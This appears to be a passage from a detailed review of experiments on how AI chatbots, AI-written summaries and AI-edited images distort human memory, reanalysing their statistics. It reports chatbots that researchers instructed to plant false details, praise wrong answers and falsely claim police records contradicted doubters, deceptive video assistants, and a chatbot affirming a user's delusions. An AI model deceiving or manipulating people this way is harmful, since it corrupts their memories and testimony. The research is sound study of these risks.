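After another short break, all four groups took the memory test. It had 25 new questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", and participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The researchers counted each answer above 4 on one of the five critical items as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants took the test again.

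The researchers instructed GPT-4 to call correct answers to the 20 ordinary questions consistent with the evidence and to dispute wrong ones. On the five misleading questions, it had to treat the false detail as true, so it praised people who accepted the detail and disagreed with people who questioned it. The researchers also encouraged it to stress how important a detail was and to add observations. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, then added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and that this could help the police catch them.

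The chatbot asked another participant about a customer threatened by "the robber with the tattoo", and the participant replied, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." The chatbot answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and added that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. On the memory test, the participant reported having seen the tattoo.

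The chatbot had no real police records, but it had been right about most of the other questions, which may have made the claim easier to believe.

### False answers at once and a week later

The table gives the share of critical items that each group answered falsely, and how much higher that share was in the GPT-4 group than in each of the others.

| Group | False answers at once | False answers a week later | GPT-4 group's lead at once | GPT-4 group's lead a week later |
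|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 9.6 points | 8.4 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% | – | – |

These percentages are shares of answers. In one place Chan and colleagues write that the chatbot misled 36.4% of users, but that figure is 91 false answers out of a possible 250. At least 35 of the 50 people in the chatbot group (70%) must have given one or more false answers, because the group averaged 1.82 per person with a standard deviation of 1.24. The control group gave 27 false answers in total, so at most 27 of its members gave one or more.

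The misinformation effect was about 26 percentage points for the GPT-4 chatbot and 11 for the online form, relative to the control group's baseline of 10.8%.

On the first day, the GPT-4 group gave reliably more false answers than each of the other groups. A week later, it still gave reliably more than the control group, but its differences from the online form and scripted chatbot groups were small enough to be due to chance. The GPT-4 group's rate of false answers had hardly changed, while the control group's had nearly doubled.

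Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. Feedback can't be the reason, because the rate also stayed almost level in the scripted group, which received none. The memory test may have affected the comparison. Everyone answered "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" on the first day, and a week later some people may have remembered the tattoo but not that it came from the test. This would raise the control group's rate most, since the test was where that group first came across the false details. Ordinary forgetting could also have made the control group more willing to guess.

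### What the confidence scores measure

Chan and colleagues also report that people in the GPT-4 group were about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group, with same-day averages of 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. The scoring method is a reason to doubt this interpretation.

A confidence score was the distance between the person's answer and the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so an answer of 5 scored 1 and an answer of 7 scored 3. Only answers above 4 counted as false memories, so every false memory scored at least 1. An average of 0.475 is therefore possible only if people with no false memory were included as zeros. The published standard error supports this because it fits an average over about 44 people in the control group, which gave only 27 false answers.

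With zeros included, a group's average rises when more of its members have a false memory, even if nobody is more confident. If 80% of the GPT-4 group and 37% of the control group had at least one false memory, and these people's confidence averaged 1.28 in both groups, the group averages would be 1.02 and 0.47, almost exactly as published. So the chatbot may have misled more people without making them more confident than the people in the control group who also had false memories. The same problem affects the finding that confidence was still higher a week later, when the averages were 1.12 and 0.68.

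The figures suggest that people held their false memories less firmly than their true ones. Since at least 35 people in the GPT-4 group had a false memory, their average confidence in those memories can't have been much above 1.5. Average confidence in true memories was 2.26 in the same group and did not differ reliably between the four groups.

The test also had no question asking people to describe what they remembered. In the previous section's terms, it measured yes answers and, less clearly, confident yes answers.

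### Whether the AI made the difference

Putting the questions in a chat window and presenting the program as a police chatbot seems to have had little effect, since the scripted chatbot did not produce reliably more false answers than the online form. The paper's title attributes the result to conversational AI, but the GPT-4 group differed from the scripted group mainly in the comments, which by the best estimate raised the rate of false answers by 9.6 points.

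The comments confirmed the answer, repeated the false detail, often added new details around it, and told doubters that the evidence was against them. Repetition alone might account for the result. The gap between the two chatbot groups was about 0.38 standard deviations, the same as the average effect of repeating misinformation in the 19 results that O'Donnell and colleagues combined.

Confirming feedback could also explain the result, since it strengthened false memories when Zaragoza and colleagues used human interviewers. But Chan and colleagues had no group in which a person or the scripted program gave the same comments as GPT-4, though they could easily have scripted the program to reply "That is consistent with the evidence" after every false answer. Without such groups, nobody can tell whether the feedback worked better because a language model wrote it, or whether people would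 have believed a detective more.

The experiment compared the chatbots with a form, and no person interviewed the participants. Later accounts have blurred this point. Loftus and colleagues write in their 2025 review that the chatbots produced more false memories than a "more conventional" way of interviewing. The MIT Media Lab goes further in a summary of this and two related experiments, attributing to AI systems "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory".

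The chatbot's immediate effect was strong but well within the range that researchers have produced with written accounts and human questioners, so its size does not justify the word "unprecedented". On the scale used in the meta-analysis of 480 misinformation studies, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the control group was about 1.2 standard deviations at first and 0.7 after a week. The average effect in the meta-analysis is 0.735, and if its effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten are larger than 1.2. This comparison is rough because the studies used different events and tests.

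The closest evidence to a direct comparison of chatbots and people is an experiment with a social robot by Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023), cited by Chan and colleagues. The robot gave people incorrect words before a memory test. People took 77% of these words into their own memories, and the robot influenced them about as much as a human partner did. If that result extends to chatbots, a chatbot that misleads a witness would do roughly as much harm as a person who said the same things.

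Chan and colleagues also blame sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot would have confirmed the false answer about the camera, but it would also have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo. The chatbot in the experiment contradicted that participant because its instructions required it to. The experiment tested the effects of false feedback from a chatbot, so it provides no evidence of how often chatbots give such feedback without being instructed to.

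The experiment also did not identify a clear type of person who is easy to mislead. The researchers had predicted that factors such as age, gender and education would matter, but none of these three made a reliable difference, and neither did how much people trusted the AI. People with less experience of chatbots gave more false answers, but so did people with more experience of AI in general. Chan and colleagues suggest that general experience of AI may not teach people about the mistakes chatbots make. A third link, between false answers and an interest in crime, was weaker and could easily be due to chance, since the analysis included 17 estimates.

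### Discussing an article with a misleading chatbot

The police chatbot asked fixed questions and misled people about something they had seen. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, examined a freer conversation about something people had read. It also included a chatbot that discussed the same material honestly, a comparison the first experiment lacked.

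The fullest public description of the procedure is by the psychologist Vladimir Hedrih for the news site PsyPost (Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). The 180 participants each read one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 36:

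- One group did nothing further before the test.
- Two groups read a summary of the article by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One summary was accurate and the other mixed false points with true ones.
- Two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was either honest or slipped false points into the conversation.

Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had, and the other five were the false ones. People could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence.

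This test measures memory for the source of each point as well as its content. A participant might remember a claim from the chat but wrongly attribute it to the article. A false answer is therefore close to what psychologists call a source-monitoring failure, although some participants may have guessed.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident about their correct memories than people in the honest groups. The honest conversation did not have these effects, so talking to a chatbot about an article does not seem to damage memory in itself.

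Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary "increased false memory occurrence", whereas Hedrih reports that the increase was slight and could have been due to chance. These accounts can both be true, because the group that read the summary gave more false answers than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract uses the word "significantly" only for the chatbot.

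The experiment would probably have detected a typical misinformation effect but could easily have missed a weaker one, so its result does not show that a misleading summary is harmless. With 36 people per group, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is slightly below the average misinformation effect, and would usually have missed a difference half that size. Other researchers have since tested AI-written summaries with a day's delay before reading.

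The size of the chatbot's effect is harder to determine. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned online article about the experiment, reports that false memories were 2.92 times as common after the misleading conversation as in the control group. The ratio alone doesn't show how many people the chatbot misled, because it could describe a rise from 5% to 15% or from 20% to 58%.

In an example from the same article, the chatbot was discussing shoplifting in Britain when it mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a cover for surveillance. It then asked what the user thought about the balance between security and privacy. As with the question about the barn, a user can answer without considering whether the claim is true.

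Conversation may have misled people more than the summary did because they had to think about the false points to reply. A discussion can also take longer and return to the same claim several times. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both groups the same false statements the same number of times.

Hedrih notes other limits. The researchers tested memory right after the conversation, and the articles had no personal importance for the participants. In ordinary life, people usually hear about a subject from more than one source and can check the points that matter to them.

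In both experiments, the models gave false information because the researchers told them to. Researchers have used newer models in the same way. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants could ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash about videos. In the third round of one condition, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong but believable answers. Such experiments can show how people respond to a deceptive model, but not how often a model deceives people in ordinary use.

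### Chatbots compared with human interviewers

Several teams have directly compared chatbots with human interviewers to see whether a chatbot can collect a good account from a witness. None of them had the interviewers plant false details.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, tested 78 children aged six to eight. The children watched a video showing behaviour that someone could mistake for abuse in another setting. Either ChatGPT or an untrained adult then chose the questions. A researcher asked the children ChatGPT's questions, so the experiment compared the questions, not the experience of talking to a machine or a person.

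Children whose questions came from ChatGPT gave less false information in total, but ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. The amount of false information per question was about the same for both kinds of interviewer. ChatGPT's questions each produced more new correct information on average, but the total amount of correct information did not differ.

The human interviewers in that experiment had no training. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) describes two further experiments, the second with trained interviewers. In the first, a language model or a person wrote the opening questions meant to put the child at ease, and all the children then answered the same questions about what they had seen. Children remembered the event more accurately after the model's opening questions. In the second, the opening was the same for everyone, and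 the model or a trained interviewer chose the questions about the event. The model asked fewer open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", than the trained interviewers did. Each of its questions drew more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event.

It made no significant difference in either experiment whether a person or an animated character asked the questions. This is some evidence that the wording of a question matters more than who asks it, at least for children answering questions that are not deliberately misleading.

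Adults can also benefit from an early interview with a chatbot. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) divided 90 mock witnesses into three groups of 30. Ten minutes after the event, one group gave a brief account to a person and another gave one to ChatCharlie, a chatbot that asks a series of simple questions modelled on British police guidance. The third group gave no early account. A week later, everyone had a full interview with a person.

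| Early account | Correct details a week later (out of 111) | Share of reported details that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| To the chatbot | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

People interviewed by the chatbot did about as well as those interviewed by a human, and both groups remembered far more than people who had given no early account. Practice at recalling the event probably explains this, as with the students who wrote down a story soon after hearing it. The results for invented details are less clear. Dando and Adam write that both early interviews reduced them, but in their published averages, people who had given no early account invented the fewest details (0.73 per person, compared with 0.87 after the chatbot and 1.63 after the human interview).

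Unlike the police chatbot in the robbery experiment, ChatCharlie asks people what they saw without supplying details, and it is designed to store their answers without judging them. This suggests that the false content and the feedback caused the harm in the robbery experiment, since answering a chatbot's questions can improve later recall. However, no experiment has tested the two designs on the same event.

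### A chatbot with instructions not to lead

A general-purpose chatbot has no such fixed list of questions. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, tested whether instructions could make such a chatbot better at helping a witness. They showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an apparent shop robbery. In the video, people fall down and a yellow liquid spills, but no weapon is clearly visible. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement with help from GPT-4.

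Thirteen people used GPT-4 as it normally works. The other 15 used a version with instructions based on a standard protocol for questioning witnesses. This version asked open questions about whatever the person had already mentioned and avoided suggesting answers. If someone mentioned a vehicle, for example, it could ask what colour the vehicle was but not whether it was red. One participant said it had asked about the shelves and people's clothes, which the participant would not have thought to describe.

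An hour later, both groups answered 50 factual questions about the video. Their average scores were almost identical, at 24.2 correct answers. This is weak evidence that the instructions make no difference, because the groups were small and the test may have been too hard to reveal any benefit. Guessing yes or no on every question would give about 25 correct answers on average. The experiment also had no group that wrote the statement alone, so it can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory.

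The group that used ordinary GPT-4 did judge the intruder in the video less favourably, with an average score of 8.2 compared with 10.0 in the other group, on a scale from 3 to 21. An effect of this kind could matter for a delayed rating, but it was the only statistically significant difference among the four kinds of judgement that Zhou and colleagues tested, and only barely so (*p* = 0.043). With four tests, one result of that strength could easily be luck.

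Among people who used the version with instructions, those who felt they understood the event more clearly tended to score higher on the factual questions, with a correlation of 0.55. This pattern did not appear with ordinary GPT-4, where people who felt surer of the event tended to rate GPT-4's output as more accurate. If this held up in a larger study, it would mean that neutral questions help people judge how good their memory is. With only 15 people, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.83.

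## AI-written summaries of events people have seen

A chatbot can ask people questions and respond to what they say, so it has more ways to influence them than a written summary does. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that a misleading summary increased false memories, but a misleading chatbot increased them more. In September 2026, a larger experiment in which people read the summary a day or two after the event found a strong effect. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) first tested how well two AI models could summarise a short video, then how a summary with one false detail affected people who had watched the video.

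### Twenty summaries of a 25-second accident

The researchers used two animated clips made with *Grand Theft Auto V*, part of the game series that Wiechert and colleagues used for their replication. In both clips, a red car drives up to a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only important difference is that the junction has a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, summarised each clip five times. The researchers prompted them for a factual and neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation.

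On average, the summaries left out 51.6%, or about ten, of the 19 central details that Sim and colleagues had listed in advance. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and one stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road. Each summary contained seven to 21 mistakes. The table uses the breakdown of mistakes in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) and matches each kind with its closest counterpart from the earlier experiments on memory.

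| Kind of mistake | Summaries with at least one | Closest counterpart in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving something out | 20 of 20 | A control item, which the account does not mention |
| Getting a central detail wrong | 13 of 20 | A critical item, such as the wrong tool |
| Getting a minor detail wrong | 18 of 20 | A critical item, such as the wrong road sign |
| Adding something that was not there, such as an extra vehicle | 12 of 20 | The barn |

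Omissions were the most common mistake, but they are the least likely to cause a misinformation effect. A summary that left out the collision would badly mislead someone who had never seen the video, but a witness would probably notice that the main event was missing. False statements are more likely to distort a witness's memory, and most of the summaries also contained some.

Twenty summaries of two nearly identical cartoons can't provide a general error rate for AI. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) covers a wider range of material, and its results are less bleak. Of the AI summaries it rated, covering 120 video clips, 64.2% included everything legally relevant that was visible in the clip, but only 55% were free of factual errors. Results evidently depend a great deal on the video, the model and the prompt, and newer models may do better. An agent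 that recaps a hotel booking works from a text record, so its error rate could be very different.

### Reading about the wrong sign

For the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues recruited 360 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first session, participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip itself. One question asked whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. About half the participants had read a summary that named the right sign, and the others had read one that named the wrong sign. The analysis covered the 328 people who completed both sessions and passed the attention checks.

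Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. This gap of about 39 percentage points is similar to the 34-point gap that Loftus, Miller and Burns found in their first experiment in 1978, when the false sign appeared in a question.

Both gaps overstate the harm, because both compare misled people with people who had just read the correct answer. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that misleading summaries "cut correct memory recall from 83.6% to 44.8%", as if people remembered the sign 83.6% of the time without help. The unaided rate is unknown, because Sim and colleagues had no group whose summary left the sign out. In the 1978 experiment, which had such a group, the harm from false information made up about three-quarters of the total gap. The same proportion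 here would put the harm at roughly 29 percentage points, which is still large.

Participants answered 91.4% of the other 11 questions about the video correctly, according to Khusainov's (2026) article on the Russian site Medical Insider, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* ("Flawed AI summaries can distort memories of events"). Nearly all of them (96.6%) knew that the accident had happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention. So they had not simply forgotten or ignored the video. But these questions can't serve as the missing baseline, because a road sign may be much harder to remember than whether it was day or night.

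A score of 44.8% is also too close to 50% to show that misled readers did worse than chance. With about 164 of them, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 52%. Some probably remembered the sign they had seen while a similar number chose the one they had read about, so a score near 50% doesn't mean they were all guessing.

### How far the result extends

Sim and colleagues added the false sign to the summary deliberately, and it was not a mistake that an AI model had made about the video. They started with one of ChatGPT's better summaries, removed the sentences about details that differed between the two clips, and inserted sentences from other AI outputs. This let them compare two texts that were otherwise nearly the same. They therefore tested a good summary with one planted error, whereas the summaries in the first part of the study had at least seven errors each.

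Someone who remembers the crash and reads in an AI summary that the pedestrian never entered the road has an obvious reason to doubt the whole summary. But O'Donnell and Chan found no inoculation effect from blatant falsehoods, so even a very poor summary might still mislead people about the sign. If models improve until they make only an occasional plausible error, their summaries will be more like the text in the experiment. They would contain fewer errors to mislead people, but each one might be harder to notice.

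The timing probably contributed to the strong effect. Participants read the summary a day or two after watching the video, when their memory had had time to fade, and took the test straight afterwards. In 1978, misinformation distorted memory most under similar conditions. Because the test came so soon after the summary, the experiment provides no evidence about how long the effect lasts. In the Lisbon example, though, the user gives the rating soon after the recap, so a brief effect would be enough to change the score.

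Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes the summaries as "implanting false memories", but the study used a standard test, which can't distinguish whether people's memories changed or they relied on the summary. The result also depends on a single detail. People might be harder to mislead about something they cared about, such as a request they made themselves.

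### When readers know that an AI wrote the text

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. All the summaries were based on ChatGPT's text. Among misled readers, 46.3% of those who believed an AI wrote the summary chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person did, a difference that was not statistically significant. How much people trusted AI and how often they used chatbots made no reliable difference either.

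These results are good evidence that the label does not strongly protect readers, but they do not rule out a modest effect. The percentages imply about 80 misled readers under each label. With groups of that size, the AI label could plausibly have raised accuracy by as much as 18 points or lowered it by as much as 12.

The label might not help because knowing who wrote a text doesn't reveal which part of it is wrong. Lindsay's warning was far more useful because his participants learned that the later account contained no correct answers to the test. "Written by AI" also doesn't suggest a motive to mislead, unlike "written by the driver's lawyer" in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment. Readers may have assumed that an AI and a transcriber would both report a road sign correctly.

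Every participant read text by the same model, so the comparison shows the effect of what people believed about the author, but not whether AI writing misleads people more than human writing does. The similarity to the 1978 result gives little reason to think it does. However, AI changes how easily and how often people receive a written account of something they have just experienced.

### Relying on witnesses to catch mistakes

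Organisations that use AI to write reports often depend on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the output before anyone acts on it. This person may have witnessed the event. Police officers in several American states, for instance, file reports that software has drafted from their body camera audio. Sim and colleagues argue that the AI's mistakes can distort the very memory that makes a witness seem ideal for checking the report.

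If the officer approves a draft that names the wrong sign and comes to remember that sign, the officer's later testimony will match the report. A court could then take the match as confirmation, although both statements come from the same error.

Officers who review a draft have a reason to look for errors, which may make them more alert than people who are simply reading a summary. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to police work in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. The same team reports in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, that errors distorted people's memory and perceptions of the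 incident. Actively reviewing the report was one of two safeguards that gave partial protection. The change in perceptions is especially relevant to delayed ratings, which are also overall judgements.

People can miss an AI's mistakes even when they can check the original. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, about 900 people answered questions about videos they could watch. An honest AI assistant raised their accuracy by 3–7% when they had viewed the relevant part of the video and by 27–35% when they had not. An assistant instructed to deceive them lowered it by up to 32%.

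Relying on the assistant was reasonable when it was accurate, because it improved people's answers and saved them time, but the same habit made them vulnerable to false answers. Similarly, the user in the Lisbon example has little reason to scroll back through the original conversation if they have found the agent's earlier statements accurate.

### Losing track of what the AI contributed

People who can still tell which claims came from an AI can discount those claims if they learn that the AI was unreliable. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments, with 295 and 242 participants, on whether people keep track of which claims came from an AI. Participants read standardised information about medication and a reply from an AI, then chose a medication. The researchers varied how severely the reply "hallucinated", or presented false claims as fact.

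In the first experiment, stronger hallucinations changed how people understood one of the risks and made them more likely to confuse the sources of what they had read, especially for an invented causal mechanism. In the second experiment, participants explained their decision aloud, and those who had received stronger hallucinations used more of the false content and relied less on the original evidence. They also reasoned less well about where the information had come from when they later recalled the interaction. Stronger hallucinations had more limited effects on what participants passed on to others and on their later reflections.

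People may be especially likely to misremember where an invented mechanism came from, because they can use it to explain other things they know. Someone who has used a claim in their own argument may also remember it together with some of their own thinking, so it seems like something they worked out or read in the original material.

The claim that the morning flights to Lisbon were full is an explanation of this kind, because it gives the user a reason for the late arrival. The user might repeat it when telling a friend about the trip, and by the time they rate the agent, it may seem like something they had known all along. The medication experiments make this plausible, although they dealt with written information about drugs, not people's memories of their own past.

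### Remembering together with an AI

In *Hallucinating with AI*, a preprint of a paper published in 2026, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) argues that the harm can go beyond confusion about sources. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that remembering and reasoning can be spread across a person and their tools. For example, someone who keeps every appointment in a diary partly relies on the diary to remember. On this view, people who regularly use a chatbot to recall and describe their lives can form false beliefs and memories jointly with it.

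The error can start with the AI. ScienceBlog describes Osler's thought experiment about a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a chatbot to keep track of his favourite places in New York. The chatbot adds a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", and he may come to believe that it exists and even remember visiting it.

The error can also start with the user. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail brought his own delusions to conversations with a chatbot called Sarai, which affirmed them and built on them. Osler argues that false beliefs can become established and grow in this way.

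These cases show how such errors could arise, but not how often they do. Zaragoza and colleagues found experimental support for a milder version of the second kind. People were more likely to remember their own inventions as real after an interviewer had confirmed them. Ordinary source confusion and trust could explain that result, and perhaps the imaginary museum too, without the theory that a memory can be partly outside a person's head.

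Osler identifies a risk that the road-sign experiment could not test. Participants in that experiment watched the video before they read anything, so some could notice the false sign. The man in the thought experiment depends on the chatbot because his memory is failing, so he may have nothing to compare its list with. Osler thinks a false memory would be especially likely if the chatbot also generated a photograph of the man at the museum.

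## AI-edited images and AI-generated video

A picture shows what a false detail would have looked like, which a chatbot or a written summary can only describe. In the first studies of how false pictures affect memory, psychologists used photographs they had altered by hand.

### Photographs altered by hand

Wade and colleagues (2002) asked relatives of 20 students for childhood photographs and for confirmation that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon. They cut the student and at least one family member out of a real photograph and pasted them into the basket of a balloon. In three interviews over one to two weeks, the students looked at this picture and three genuine ones and said what they remembered. If they remembered nothing, the interviewer asked them to close their eyes and imagine the ride, and to keep trying for a few minutes every night.

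By the last interview, raters judged that ten students (50%) had some memory of the ride. Four of them (20% of all students) had clear memories. The other six had partial memories, meaning they added details, such as who had been there, but did not say they remembered taking the ride. Students with clear false memories were on average 67% confident that the ride had happened, compared with 25% for those with partial ones. Students' confidence in real events they recalled averaged 91%. In a later replication by Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event.

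One of the students in 2002 began with "no memory whatsoever" of the balloon. By the third interview, the student was "pretty certain" that it had happened at a local school and that their mother had stayed on the ground to take the photograph. The photograph showed neither detail. On average, less than 30% of what students reported about an event was visible in the photograph, so it seems to have worked mainly by getting them to imagine the rest. But every student also did the imagination exercises, so the experiment can't show how much the photograph contributed.

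Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing history*, altered photographs of public events. They showed 187 Italian students the famous picture of a man facing a line of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and a picture of a peaceful march in Rome. In the altered versions, they added crowds on both sides of the tanks in Beijing, and police and aggressive-looking demonstrators among the marchers in Rome. Students who saw the altered Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many people had taken part. Those who saw the altered Rome picture rated the march as more violent and more negative, and 67% of them said that people had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the original. In a second experiment, with 112 people aged 50 to 84, those who saw the altered Rome picture were less willing to join a similar protest.

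These answers may not have come from memory. The students answered shortly after seeing the photographs, and someone who knew little about the march could infer from a picture of angry demonstrators that people had probably been hurt. A third of those who saw the peaceful version also reported injuries, presumably by guessing. The experiment is stronger evidence that a false picture can change people's opinion of an event, because ratings are closer to a measure of opinion than of memory.

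### Why words can work as well as pictures

People tend to treat a photograph as proof that something happened. A photograph also supplies details such as faces, colours and positions, and people use that kind of detail to judge whether a memory came from experience. Seeing a picture of an event makes the event familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for memory.

In *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, Nash tested whether doctored pictures affect what people believe about the past, even when they are obviously fake. He added protesters and unrest to pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and of the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. Some participants saw a version with a written disclaimer or with deliberately poor editing. Nash concluded that a picture can quickly influence these beliefs even when it is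 plainly not credible. Pictures therefore seem to do more than serve as proof, perhaps by making the scene familiar or easy to imagine.

A written story can also make people imagine a scene. When Garry and Wade compared the two methods for the balloon ride, 80% of those who read a false account formed a false memory, against 50% of those who saw a false photograph. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Face/Off* that a photograph is so specific that it leaves people less to imagine, so they produce less material they could later mistake for a memory. A photograph also gives people more details to object to. Wade and colleagues had worried that a student might recognise the picture of their father from another photograph and reject the whole scene.

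### Four versions of the same pictures

AI has made such pictures much easier to produce. Phones now come with tools that remove bystanders or combine several shots into one, and other programs turn a still photograph into a video. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025) tested how these edits affect memory. Elizabeth Loftus was again a co-author.

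The 200 American participants looked through 24 photographs in two minutes. These included holiday pictures, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. After two minutes of Pac-Man, participants looked through a second set of 24, which differed between four groups of about 50 people:

- The control group saw the original photographs again.
- A second group saw five-second videos that an AI program had made from the originals.
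- A third group saw photographs after the researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI to edit 12 of the 24.
- A fourth group saw AI videos made from the edited set.

The edits changed people (a woman's expression, a runner's ethnicity), objects (an added military vehicle or stop sign) or surroundings (a different time of day, melting ice removed). Participants then answered one question about each original photograph, such as whether they remembered seeing the bride smile. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted wrong answers as false memories, but not "unsure" answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers about the 12 photographs that had edited versions.

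| Second set | All 12 pictures | People | Objects | Surroundings | Confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs (control) | 18.9% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 9.5% | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 24.0% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 4.38 |
| AI-edited photographs | 31.4% | 41.8% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 5.41 |

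The edited photographs produced 1.67 times as many false answers as the originals, and the videos of edited photographs produced 2.05 times as many. The differences are about 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations, which is large but not unusual for an experiment on misinformation. The four groups did about equally well on the 12 photographs that the researchers had not edited, so it is unlikely that some groups were less careful than others.

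Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that video "significantly" amplifies the distortion, but the direct evidence for this is mixed. People who saw edited photographs as videos gave reliably fewer correct answers than those who saw them as stills (43.8% against 53.9%), but the paper reports no reliable difference in false answers. The effect is clearer when averaged over edited and original pictures. Animation added about six percentage points to the rate of false answers, which is more than chance would easily produce, and editing added about 14. Animation seems to have increased errors nearly as much for the original photographs as for the edited ones. It may therefore cause errors of its own, because a program that animates a photograph has to invent what happens next.

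According to the paper, false answers rose the most for edits to surroundings, to 2.2 times the control rate, but its own percentages (9.5% and 33.3%) give a ratio of 3.5. That ratio is high mainly because the control group made few mistakes about surroundings. In percentage points, the increases are similar, at 26 for people, 24 for surroundings and 21 for objects. The percentages are also possible only if each type had three pictures, which leaves out three of the 12. By subtraction, false answers about those three rose only from about 31% to 39%. With so few pictures, the differences between types of edit could easily reflect the particular pictures the researchers chose.

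Confidence in false answers was 1.19 times as high after the edited videos as in the control group. Part of this difference may come from scoring people who gave no false answers as having zero confidence, as in the robbery experiment with the police chatbot, which several of the same researchers ran. Confidence varied about twice as much in the control group as in the group that saw edited photographs, which is consistent with this scoring problem. If six people in the control group gave no false answers and were scored as zeros, the others would have averaged about 5.2, close to the 5.4 in the edited-video group.

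Younger people gave slightly more false answers. Each year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer false answers, so a 60-year-old would give about 1.2 fewer than a 20-year-old. Most research on misinformation has found older adults more suggestible. But the published model relates age only to the total number of false answers, so it doesn't show that the edits affected younger people more. None of the other factors, including familiarity with AI filters and distrust of the media, made a reliable difference.

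### Which set of pictures people were remembering

Participants learned from the introduction that they would see a set of images, then "filtered" versions of them, and then give feedback on the filter. Every picture in the second set also had the label "AI-enhanced image", even in the control group. So people knew that a program had altered the second set but not how, and many would expect a filter to change the light or colours rather than add a military vehicle.

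Someone who hadn't noticed the bride's expression the first time could therefore reasonably infer it from the filtered version. They would then answer wrongly without having lost a real memory or formed a false one. Participants must often have missed details, since they had two minutes to view 24 photographs, an average of five seconds each.

Participants took the test straight after viewing the second set, when the edited pictures were freshest in their memory. They saw each photograph again with the critical detail hidden, so it matched the edited version as well as the original. The question about the bride referred to "the original picture", but another published example, about military presence, referred only to "the picture". Some people who expected to give feedback on a filter may have described the filtered pictures rather than the originals.

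False memories may have replaced true ones. If people who remembered nothing had relied on the edited pictures, the groups that saw them should have given fewer "unsure" answers than the control group. But the share of these answers was similar in every group, at 15% to 18%, and false answers mostly replaced correct ones. However, the control group saw each correct detail twice, and the second viewing probably turned some of its "unsure" answers into correct ones, which could hide such a difference.

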